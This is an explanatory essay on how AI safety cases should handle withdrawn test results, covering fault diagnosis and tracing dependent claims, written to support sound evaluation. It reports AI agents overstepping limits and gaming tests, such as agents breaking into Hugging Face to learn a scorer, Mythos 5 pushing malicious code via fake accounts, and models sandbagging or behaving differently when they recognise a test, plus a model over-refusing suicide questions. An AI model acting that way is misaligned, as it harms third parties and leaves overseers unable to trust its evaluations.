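# Withdrawn test results in AI safety cases: what happens to the claim, how to rebuild the evidence, and who must be told

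## What a safety case is and what withdrawing a result means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and other safety-critical industries, including aviation and defence, took it up later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes its spread to dissatisfaction with the traditional approach to assurance, which was to follow set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case requires the company to do this and to justify, with evidence, its claim that the system is safe.

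Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch, risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can access the model and which safeguards are running. They also presume that the system is unsafe unless somebody argues convincingly that it is safe, which matters a good deal once a piece of evidence is withdrawn.

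Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They also acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### How a test result enters the argument

One common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, divides a safety case into those three parts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts a reader can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

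AI developers have often left the argument unstated. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and it shows how many steps connect a test score to a safety claim. The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level consists of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. Evaluators then set a threshold by measuring or estimating how well people of different skill levels do on the same tasks. If the AI system scores no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" would,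 the conclusion is that it cannot lift a non-expert to that level.

Every step depends on an assumption, and each assumption is a separate claim in the template. The tasks must resemble the real attack, and the threshold must match real skill. The evaluators must have run the test without material errors and drawn out everything the model can do, using good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training. When all of this holds, a low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a broken test can produce a low score even if the model is capable.

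Suppose a developer wants to release Model M and claims that the model cannot attack a small company network without expert help. (The model, the developer and the numbers are invented.) The safety case offers three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The developer's internal suite of 200 tasks | 8 solved, or 4% (95% Wilson interval 2.0 to 7.7%) |
| E2 | An outside evaluator's simulated network | Completed in 0 of 10 attempts |
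| E3 | An expert review | Supports the claim |

The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a margin of error around a proportion. Here, any success rate from 2.0% to 7.7% on tasks of this kind would fit the 8 successes reasonably well. Before the test, the developer had decided that the upper end of the interval must stay below 10%, so Model M passed.

Then the developer learns that a tool had failed to install in 50 of the 200 tasks, which made those 50 unsolvable. All 8 of Model M's successes were among the other 150. The developer withdraws E1.

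### Two uses: inability and safeguards

Model M's developer argues that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place. This is called an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues call it the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on it for systems at the time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took a similar view when it set out its research on safety cases that year. It wrote that arguments from capability tests were enough for existing models, because those models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, but that much more capable models might need a different type of argument.

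In the other common use of a safety case, the developer accepts that the model may have the dangerous ability and argues that safeguards keep people from misusing it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches such a case, in which a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a threshold. Unlike an inability argument, which need not depend on time, this argument requires the developer to notice a rising risk and change the deployment before the risk crosses the threshold. The sketch allows one month for this, a figure the paper describes as arbitrary.

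Tests of safeguards often rely on a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards. AISI points out that a red team's failure counts as evidence for the safeguards only if there are separate grounds for thinking the team was capable and had good reason to try.

So in both uses a failure is reassuring, whether the model fails to solve a task or the attackers fail to get through. Broken tests also produce failures. The fault in E1 therefore deserves more suspicion than a slip in arithmetic, which could have raised or lowered the score. A missing tool could only lower Model M's score, and the developer needed a lower score for release.

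### Five things that can happen to a result

People use "withdrawn" loosely for several situations that call for different responses.

A result is corrected when its value or description was wrong, someone has fixed it, and the developer still offers it as evidence. Suppose a system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety conclusions) gives a refusal rate of 97% for harmful requests, but a recount gives 94%. The developer publishes the new figure and keeps citing the test. The claim still has evidence, but a reader should check whether 94% is enough to support it.

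E1 is withdrawn because its author no longer offers it as evidence for anything. Whether a result is labelled withdrawn or corrected depends on what the developer does with it, not on how bad the fault was. If the developer had re-scored the suite and relied on the new number, the same installation failure would have led to a corrected result.

Supersession involves no fault. For example, a developer supersedes its old scores when it retires a set of 40 easy hacking puzzles because a harder and more realistic set now exists. The old scores are still true reports of what the model did, and being superseded does not make a decision based on them last year a mistake.

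A sound result can also remain in use but be withheld from publication. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redacted evidence still supports the conclusion for those who have seen it, but everyone else has to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

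In the remaining situation, new evidence contradicts the claim. For example, Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. One premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need the stealth of a top human to do so. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) offered two counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike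 case is stronger because the reviewers set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion, which Knight Capital's loss does not reach.

### Loss of support and refutation

Withdrawing a result removes support for a claim. It does not by itself show that the claim is false.

If Model M would have failed all 50 of the broken tasks anyway, a working suite would have given the same score of 8 out of 200, or 4%. If it would have solved all 50, the score would have been 58 out of 200, or 29%, far above what the preset rule allows. The installation failure is not evidence for either outcome, because it was a fault in the test environment and did not change Model M's ability.

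Barrett and colleagues' review also contains this milder kind of finding. Google DeepMind cited two works for the premise that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. The reviewers concluded that the works support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The premise could still be true even if these works don't support it, whereas the CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence against the premise about human oversight.

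E1's withdrawal weakens the case for Model M's safety, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Permission to release the model rested on that case, which is now weaker even if the model turns out to be safe. A developer with a product on sale would probably be tempted to argue that nothing has changed because nothing shows the model to be dangerous, but that argument fails under the presumption that Buhl and colleagues describe.

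E2 and E3 remain in the case, so the claim has lost some of its support but perhaps not all of it. The template can't show a partial loss because it treats each claim as either substantiated or not. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would hold the claims with varying confidence, and they suggest assigning probabilities to them as future work.

### How far developers use safety cases

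Developers have endorsed safety cases for some years. AISI noted in 2024 that Anthropic's sketch of its policy for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases". It also noted that Google DeepMind's framework listed a safety case with red-team validation as one level of mitigation. It is harder to establish whether developers use safety cases in actual decisions. Barrett and colleagues studied Google DeepMind's scheming case together with its safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy or was only exploratory research. They still found the case's reasoning unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

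OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, so they would not apply to a release decision like the one for Model M. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the guidelines' list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By November OpenAI was describing its outside assessments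 as "complementing our safety cases", which suggests that it now has such documents internally.

Much of what the public can read is more loosely argued than a safety case. System cards, and risk reports such as the ones from Anthropic that the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed, tend to give results and conclusions but leave the reader to supply much of the argument between them. When a result fails, somebody must first work out which conclusions depended on it.

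In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that the safety cases written for frontier AI are mostly justifications produced around the time of deployment. If they are right, a withdrawn result is awkward to handle, because there may be no one responsible for the safety case after the deployment decision.

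The existing templates provide for revising a safety case, but mostly for reasons other than a withdrawn result. Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to attach a revision protocol for changes in context, such as new threats, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline if there is evidence that the case is failing. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires a new case once improvements to the system exceed a preset buffer. A developer would have to stretch either provision to cover a test that its own author withdraws. OpenAI's guidelines come closer. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the discovery of a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, must immediately trigger a plan to pause all related training runs. A withdrawn result would arguably fit that wording too, at least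 where the case depended heavily on it. I have not checked whether any published AI standard, such as ISO 42001, sets a procedure for withdrawn evidence, so a developer that has to comply with one should check its text.

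## Finding out what is wrong with the result

A developer has to know what went wrong before it can work out which claims a failed result affects. A broken environment may leave most of a run usable, while deliberate underperformance by the model may leave none, and both can produce the same score.

The developer should first copy the run record to a place where nobody can edit or delete it. It can then work backwards from the published figure to the model, so that the easiest checks come first. At each step, it needs to know whether the fault raised or lowered the scores. For an inability argument, a fault that lowers scores is dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is, while one that raises them makes the result too cautious.

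### The report and the model version

Recomputing the published figure from the stored scores takes little time and distinguishes a reporting error from other faults. If only the published figure is wrong, the runs are sound and the developer can publish a correction. A copying error may help or hurt the developer's case, but selective reporting mostly favours whoever does it, as when a developer tries five prompts on a dangerous-capability test and reports only the one with the lowest score. The usual sign of selective reporting is a batch of runs in the record that the published total leaves out, and adding those runs back normally makes the result usable again.

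The developer should then check that it tested the model the claim is about, because developers keep adjusting models up to and after release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for those two models, which says the company changed their refusal boundaries after it saw them become easier to jailbreak (to talk out of their safeguards). A jailbreak score from before that change would describe a version that OpenAI did not release. Earlier versions have usually had less training, so their results tend to understate what the released model can do. The developer can find this fault by comparing the model identifier and settings in the run record with those of the released model. Such a run cannot be repaired to support the claim, although its result is still sound for the older version.

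The same settings can also suit one claim but not another. A run with the safeguards switched off is appropriate for an inability argument, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the safeguards work.

### The environment

In E1, a failed installation spoiled 50 of Model M's 200 tasks. The absence of any success in those 50 gave the developer little reason for suspicion, because Model M solved only 8 tasks in all. If all 200 tasks had worked and the 8 successes had fallen at random, there would have been about a one in ten chance that none landed in a given group of 50. For a model that solved 40 of the 200, that chance would have been less than one in 90,000, and anyone looking at the scores would have noticed the gap. This kind of fault is therefore hardest to see in the results of weak models, which are the results that inability arguments rely on.

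The developer can learn more about the fault from the logs than from the scores, and more still by running a known solution through every task. If the known solution fails on a task, the environment is at fault, and the model's failure on that task is not evidence about its ability. The tasks that pass this check may still be usable, provided the fault did not leave an unrepresentative set.

A test environment can also give a model more access than the testers intended. In four incidents that Anthropic re-identified when it searched its old transcripts, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Unintended access tends to raise a capability score because the model can look things up, but its effect on a test of behaviour is harder to predict. If a model attacks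 a real company after its testers have told it that everything is simulated, the attack is alarming, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would knowingly attack a real target.

### The scoring

A grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. It lowers the score if it is so strict that it marks correct answers wrong because they are in an unexpected format, and raises the score if it is so lenient that it accepts wrong answers. People can detect either fault by grading a random sample of the same answers by hand. The sample must include both passes and failures, because checking only the failures can't reveal a lenient grader. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to compare AI graders with human experts in this way.

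Scoring faults are among the easiest to fix. If the transcripts survive, a corrected grader can rescore them without rerunning the model.

The problem is harder when the grader works as designed but measures the wrong thing. Ryan relays Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to direct anyone in a crisis to human help. Re-scoring could still make the transcripts usable, but the developer would first need to decide what a good answer is after already seeing the answers.

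### The test items

Recent audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that faulty items are common. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, with tests that decide whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported faults in about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

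These percentages are not comparable because the audits drew on different pools. The SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath figures are shares of a whole set of problems. The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI picked because models failed them, and one would expect to find broken tests among those. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and does not give an error rate for the other 362.

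All three are capability benchmarks, and they matter here only where a safety argument cites one of their scores, for instance as evidence that a model programs too poorly to speed up AI research. In that argument, tests that reject correct solutions make the model look safer because they lower its score. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training, which raises their scores. Anyone relying on an old score would have to estimate both effects, which may not cancel out.

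Bad instructions can be as damaging as a bad answer key. In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity challenges in which some instructions mistakenly prohibited access to a network that a solver needed to cross. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with those instructions. However skilled it was, a model that obeyed them could not solve the challenge as intended, so a failure might reflect obedience rather than a lack of skill, and a success might require disobedience. I would not use those runs to measure ability. They still have some value as evidence about obedience, though a model facing an impossible instruction is in an unusual position.

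To find unsolvable items, a developer can take the tasks that the model failed, as OpenAI did, and ask a competent person to solve them under the same conditions. If the developer can identify the faulty items without looking at which answer would suit it, it can drop them and re-score the rest. Items that leaked into training are harder to deal with, because the developer may not know which ones the model has effectively memorised.

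### What the model did during the test

The problems described so far can occur even with a passive test subject, but models that act on their own for hours can also interfere with the measurement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answer keys. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises OpenAI's own account, in which the models became highly focused on solving the evaluation and tried to reach its solutions.

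On either account, a success in such a run may not reflect the skill the evaluation was meant to measure. This usually inflates the score, and the signs are searches for evaluation code or hidden files in the transcripts of successful attempts. A developer can keep the successes it can trace to an honest solution, but it should also check what else can be learned from the run. If a safety case had claimed that these agents could not break into a real company, the incident would have refuted that claim, which would matter far more than the invalid score.

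A subtler problem is what researchers call evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this can make a model look less dangerous, because it may underperform on a capability test, which is known as sandbagging, or behave better than usual on a test of conduct. According to Kumari's summary of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, a model might sandbag because a human has told it to or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of being deployed. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than its methods can detect.

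Reading what a model writes misses many cases in which it suspects a test, so a count of written remarks is only a minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, remarked that it was being tested or refused to go on in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of the later Claude Mythos Preview with interpretability tools and found signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29% of transcripts.

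The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In December 2026 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned that recognition could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. It drew on a study from the previous month by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use of the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although their reasoning mentioned a test far more often in the test (57.0 to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6 to 23.5%).

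The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain part of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, which called for the opposite response. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, the study is enough to show that a developer can't assume that recognizing the test made its model look good.

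### Training or test recognition: the dispute over Mythos 5

In AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, Mythos 5 failed by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real developer's project on the code-hosting site GitHub and used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The two organisations that examined the test have since disagreed about the incident.

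Anthropic then replayed the episode from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. XenoSpectrum writes that Anthropic and AISI both found far less of this behaviour in newer models but differ over the reason. Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being evaluated. AISI has given the same caveat about its separate tests of whether models will undermine safety research.

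Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from a lower attack rate alone. I think AISI's caution is the better guide for a safety case, because the developer has the burden of proof and must rule out the less comfortable explanation. The replays may have added to the problem. A newer model that picks up the transcript halfway reads a history of actions it did not take, which could be a clue that the situation is artificial.

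The 83% figure for Mythos 5 has a different weakness. AISI found that the model often justified attacking real targets by reasoning that they were simulated. So believing it was being tested may have made Mythos 5 behave worse, while the same belief made newer models behave better.

### When recognition is a reason to withdraw

A result shouldn't be withdrawn just because the model recognised the test. The models in OpenAI's study mentioned a test so often that withdrawing every such result would leave very little behavioural evidence about any recent model. The developer needs to know whether the result would have been different enough to change the claim if the model hadn't recognised the test.

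A developer can find out by experiment whether a model's awareness of being tested affected the result. Anthropic suppressed the internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. According to Transformer, misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. In an earlier study, OpenAI and Apollo Research altered the written reasoning instead. Training had cut covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that such actions became more common when the researchers removed awareness of the test from the model's reasoning and less common when they added it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that growing awareness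 of tests might confound its results.

What a developer should do with such findings depends on the claim. Anthropic's experiment weakens the claim that Sonnet 4.5 is better aligned than its predecessors but does not overturn it, because part of the improvement remained. A claim that Sonnet 4.5 deceives users at some specific low rate is harder to defend, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model's recognition of being tested was partly responsible for the low rates. Similarly, in OpenAI's study of warnings, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test retained some value for ranking models even though its absolute scores were quite inaccurate.

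If the claim is about an absolute rate, the developer can use the test results to estimate the rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test runs, or 2%. Its reasoning mentions a test in 800 runs, and it misbehaves in 8 of them (1%). In the other 200 runs, it misbehaves in 12 (6%). If the model would suspect a test in only 10% of real use, the expected rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6%, or 5.5%. The developer can still use the result, with less weight, to support a claim that the model misbehaves less than 20% of the time, but should withdraw it if the claim is less than 3%.

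This calculation assumes that the two groups of runs differ only in recognition. It also assumes that the model hasn't recognised the test if it doesn't say so, which the findings on Mythos Preview contradict. The model probably recognised the test without saying so in some of the 200 "unaware" runs, and if recognition improves conduct, the true rate without it is above 6%. A developer that has no unaware runs and no way to suppress recognition cannot bound the error. I would then withdraw a reassuring result on conduct whenever the claim depends on an absolute rate.

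Capability tests need a somewhat different rule, because a model can know it is being tested and still try its hardest. Recognizing the test is a reason to give the result less weight, while signs that the model held back are a reason to withdraw it. Such signs include transcripts in which the model abandons an approach that was working, or a score that jumps after a little extra training. Someone like thezvi, who expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and therefore reads an unchanged alignment score as a sign that alignment has worsened, would probably find even this rule too generous. The disagreement is about how much undetected recognition to assume, and current detection methods can't settle it.

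### Looking equally hard at welcome results

E1 came back at 4%, which was what the developer needed for release, and nobody had much reason to ask why 192 tasks had failed. If it had come back at 29%, somebody would have opened the logs the same day. Even honest people look harder for faults in results they dislike, so the faults left in a safety case will tend to favour release.

The same difficulty arises when a developer judges how serious a fault is. In April 2026 Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for Mythos Preview, and concluded that they posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the errors, and its conclusion may well be right, but it had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it had a model to deploy.

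Safety engineers call this problem confirmation bias in the search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt part of a safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, note that the search relies heavily on analysts' judgement and that some organisations search only once. They propose a checklist of seven categories, including one for the validity of evidence. They based the checklist on only six safety arguments, and their worked examples concern small drones, so an AI developer would have to write its own examples.

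The developer should fix the list of checks before any results arrive and apply all of them to every result, whichever way it came out. The person who does the checking should draw the sample at random and should not know the pass mark. (Hiding the outcome itself is rarely possible, because a transcript usually gives it away.) When a fault does turn up, the developer should look for the same fault in the results it is keeping. For Model M that includes the outside evaluator's 0 out of 10 on the simulated network, a run of failures that is every bit as welcome as E1 was. A basic list might look like this:

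| Where the fault lies | Direction of bias | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Either way; selective reporting favours the author | Recompute the figure from all stored scores |
| Model version | Earlier versions usually look less capable | Compare the identifier and settings with those of the released model |
| Environment | Missing tools lower a capability score; unintended access tends to raise it | Run a known solution through every task |
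| Scoring | A strict grader lowers the score; a lenient one raises it | Have people grade a random sample of passes and failures |
| Test items | Unsolvable items lower the score; items seen in training raise it | Ask a competent person to attempt the failed items, and search the training data for all of them |
| Model seeks the answers or the scorer | Usually raises a capability score | Read the transcripts of the successes |
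| Model recognises the test | Either way | Compare runs with and without signs of recognition |

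## Tracing the claims that relied on the result and re-weighing them

Once Model M's developer knows that a missing tool spoiled 50 of E1's 200 tasks, it has to find every claim that depended on the 4% score. In the main line of argument, the score supported the claim that Model M solves fewer than 10% of such tasks, which in turn supported the claim that Model M lacks a competent attacker's skills. That claim, together with E2 and E3, made up the case for the top-level claim that Model M cannot attack a small company network without expert help.

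The score may also have influenced other evidence in ways that no diagram of the argument shows. If the experts behind E3 saw the score before they gave their opinion, E3 partly repeats E1. The developer can only find out by asking the experts.

How much a withdrawn result affects a claim depends on how the claim combines its supports. Some claims need all of them. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, for instance, the step from a low score to inability fails if any one of its assumptions fails. Other claims have several supports that each add something, so losing one weakens the claim but doesn't defeat it. Model M's top-level claim is of this second kind, so the developer has to re-weigh it rather than strike it out.

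### What the doubt is aimed at

According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a defeater, or stated reason for doubt, can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence, or the argument connecting them.

If an engineer watched Model M take over a test network unaided, that would be a defeater against the claim and would refute it whatever E1's score was. The 50 unsolvable tasks are a defeater against the evidence. A defeater against the inference would be a reason to doubt the score's relevance even if the score were accurate. For example, the tasks might be puzzles with one known solution each, and a real network might be so different that even a sound 4% would reveal little about attacks on it.

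*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a simpler distinction between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. In these terms, the fault in E1 undercuts the claim about Model M but does not rebut it.

Where the developer must look next depends on whether the doubt concerns a claim, the evidence or the inference between them. If a claim is false, every higher claim that depends on it loses that support, even if all the tests were sound. If the evidence is faulty, the developer should look for every claim that cites it and every other result that came from the same faulty part. If the inference is wrong, repeating the test won't help, and the developer should look for the same reasoning elsewhere, including in the safety cases of its other models.

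### Methods for following a result upward

Engineers usually do this tracing by hand. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed automating part of it with labels. Each item of evidence gets a version number and a manifest listing the inputs that produced it and their versions. Each reference to a design document or similar artefact elsewhere in the argument also gets a version number. Software can then flag an item of evidence as out of date if the argument cites a later version of an artefact than the one in the manifest.

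One example is a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The engineers had analysed its software architecture for livelock, a fault in which a program keeps running but makes no progress. If somebody then simplifies the architecture and updates the version number in one part of the argument, the manifest for the livelock analysis will still list the old architecture. A tool could therefore flag the analysis as suspect, even if the person who made the change never thought of that analysis. If the manifests also recorded what went into each input, the tool could trace the dependencies further back.

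Jaradat and Graydon proposed their checks for changes to a system. A withdrawn result may not involve such a change, but one of the checks is still useful. An engineer who knows that a particular artefact is affected can search for every manifest that contains the old version. For Model M, the developer would search for the software image that lacked the tool. The search would return E1, and also E2 if the outside evaluator had used the same image and shared its manifest. It would miss anything the evaluator hadn't listed. The method is only a proposal, as Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the checks or studied whether they were feasible or worth the effort.

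Later frameworks for continuous assurance go further and monitor the running system, so that new data can prompt an update of its safety case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) object that these frameworks need someone to specify the triggers in advance and don't support changes of context. A developer would have to list the withdrawal of a test by its author as a trigger, and could easily leave it out because it concerns the evidence rather than the system.

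Their own proposal is a standard form for each defeater. It records which claim or evidence the defeater affects, who found it and how, what assumptions lie behind it, how severe it is, what the team has done about it, and what risk remains. A status field shows whether the defeater is open, mitigated or residual. The person filling in the form starts with the item directly under challenge and works outward, since one defeater can affect several parts of the argument and give rise to other defeaters. A form for E1 would list the 4% score first, then the claim about the 10% limit, then the top-level claim. It would stay open until somebody repaired or replaced the evidence, so the loss would remain on record even if staff changed.

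Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the form from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, a small drone and a molecular program for uses such as drug delivery. They also published twelve more cards from seven other systems, but left user studies to future work. In their drone example, the challenged claim is G1.2 in the text but C3.2 on the card. A reader can work out that these are the same claim, but a search for one identifier would miss the other.

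The manifests would help a developer find what the withdrawal affects, and the cards would help it track the repairs. Neither method indicates how much confidence should remain.

### Reliance on another model's tests

A search of one model's safety case can miss later documents that rely on it. For example, Anthropic's conclusion about the gravest chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, rests largely on tests of another model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The company had judged that Mythos Preview did not reach this threshold, after tests that included expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports only automated tests for this risk. The company skipped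 the tests that need human participants because it judged Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview, and it repeated the earlier conclusion. It also ran no new staff survey for its conclusion about automated AI research.

This is a reasonable way to save effort, and Anthropic is open about it. But the argument now depends on Mythos Preview not reaching the threshold and on Opus 4.8 being no more capable in the ways that matter. If Anthropic withdrew the human trials of Mythos Preview, the conclusion about Opus 4.8 would lose much of its support, even if every test of Opus 4.8 was sound.

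A fault that is conservative in one model's assessment can also be dangerous in another's if the two models are compared. If a lenient grader had inflated Mythos Preview's scores, Mythos Preview's own assessment would have erred on the side of caution. The same error would make the assessment of Opus 4.8 too reassuring, because it would raise the level that Opus 4.8 has to stay under. Before dismissing a fault as conservative, a developer should therefore check whether anyone uses the score as a baseline.

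The Opus 4.8 card does include a baseline that Anthropic considers faulty, but this error would make the new model look more capable by comparison. One test asks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview scored so low mainly because a grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. Anthropic also says it does not use this test for decisions about its thresholds, so the error matters less. Still, the explanation lets Anthropic discount an unwelcome comparison, and Anthropic gives no regraded score for Mythos Preview alongside it.

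Opus 4.8 also did slightly better at predicting the function of RNA sequences, with a correlation of 0.786 against Mythos Preview's 0.768. Anthropic added a second measure, limited to the top 5% of sequences, reasoning that someone optimising a sequence would develop only the best candidates. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The reasoning is sensible, but a measure that a developer adds in response to an awkward result should get less weight than one it chose beforehand.

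A claim can change while the evidence stays the same. Anthropic, for example, reworded the threshold after assessing Mythos Preview. It calls the change a clarification and believes its old arguments still hold under the new wording. Anyone tracing a conclusion back should check for such changes and note which edition of the earlier document the later one relied on. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by the next day had corrected its account of findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

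Safety claims that depend on an earlier model's results may become common. In its later card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its conclusion about alignment risk partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. A developer that withdraws a test result should therefore search the safety documents of every later model for comparisons with the model that was tested.

### A worked case with a withdrawn warrant

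*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an imagined company, RobotCorp, to show what can happen when one organisation reuses another's argument. RobotCorp wants an AI agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. It starts from Google DeepMind's argument that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, but RobotCorp's setting is quite different. The company counts a loss above $10 million as unacceptable, while the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case assumed a threshold of $1 billion.

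The inherited argument included a warrant, a stated reason why a step in the argument holds. The warrant assumed that a company's existing oversight works as well on an AI system as on human employees. The team withdrew it because it contained no quantity and no measurement could support or undermine it. In their view, an assumption that cannot fail a test gives the case no protection, though nobody had shown this one to be false. They left the warrant in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what had changed.

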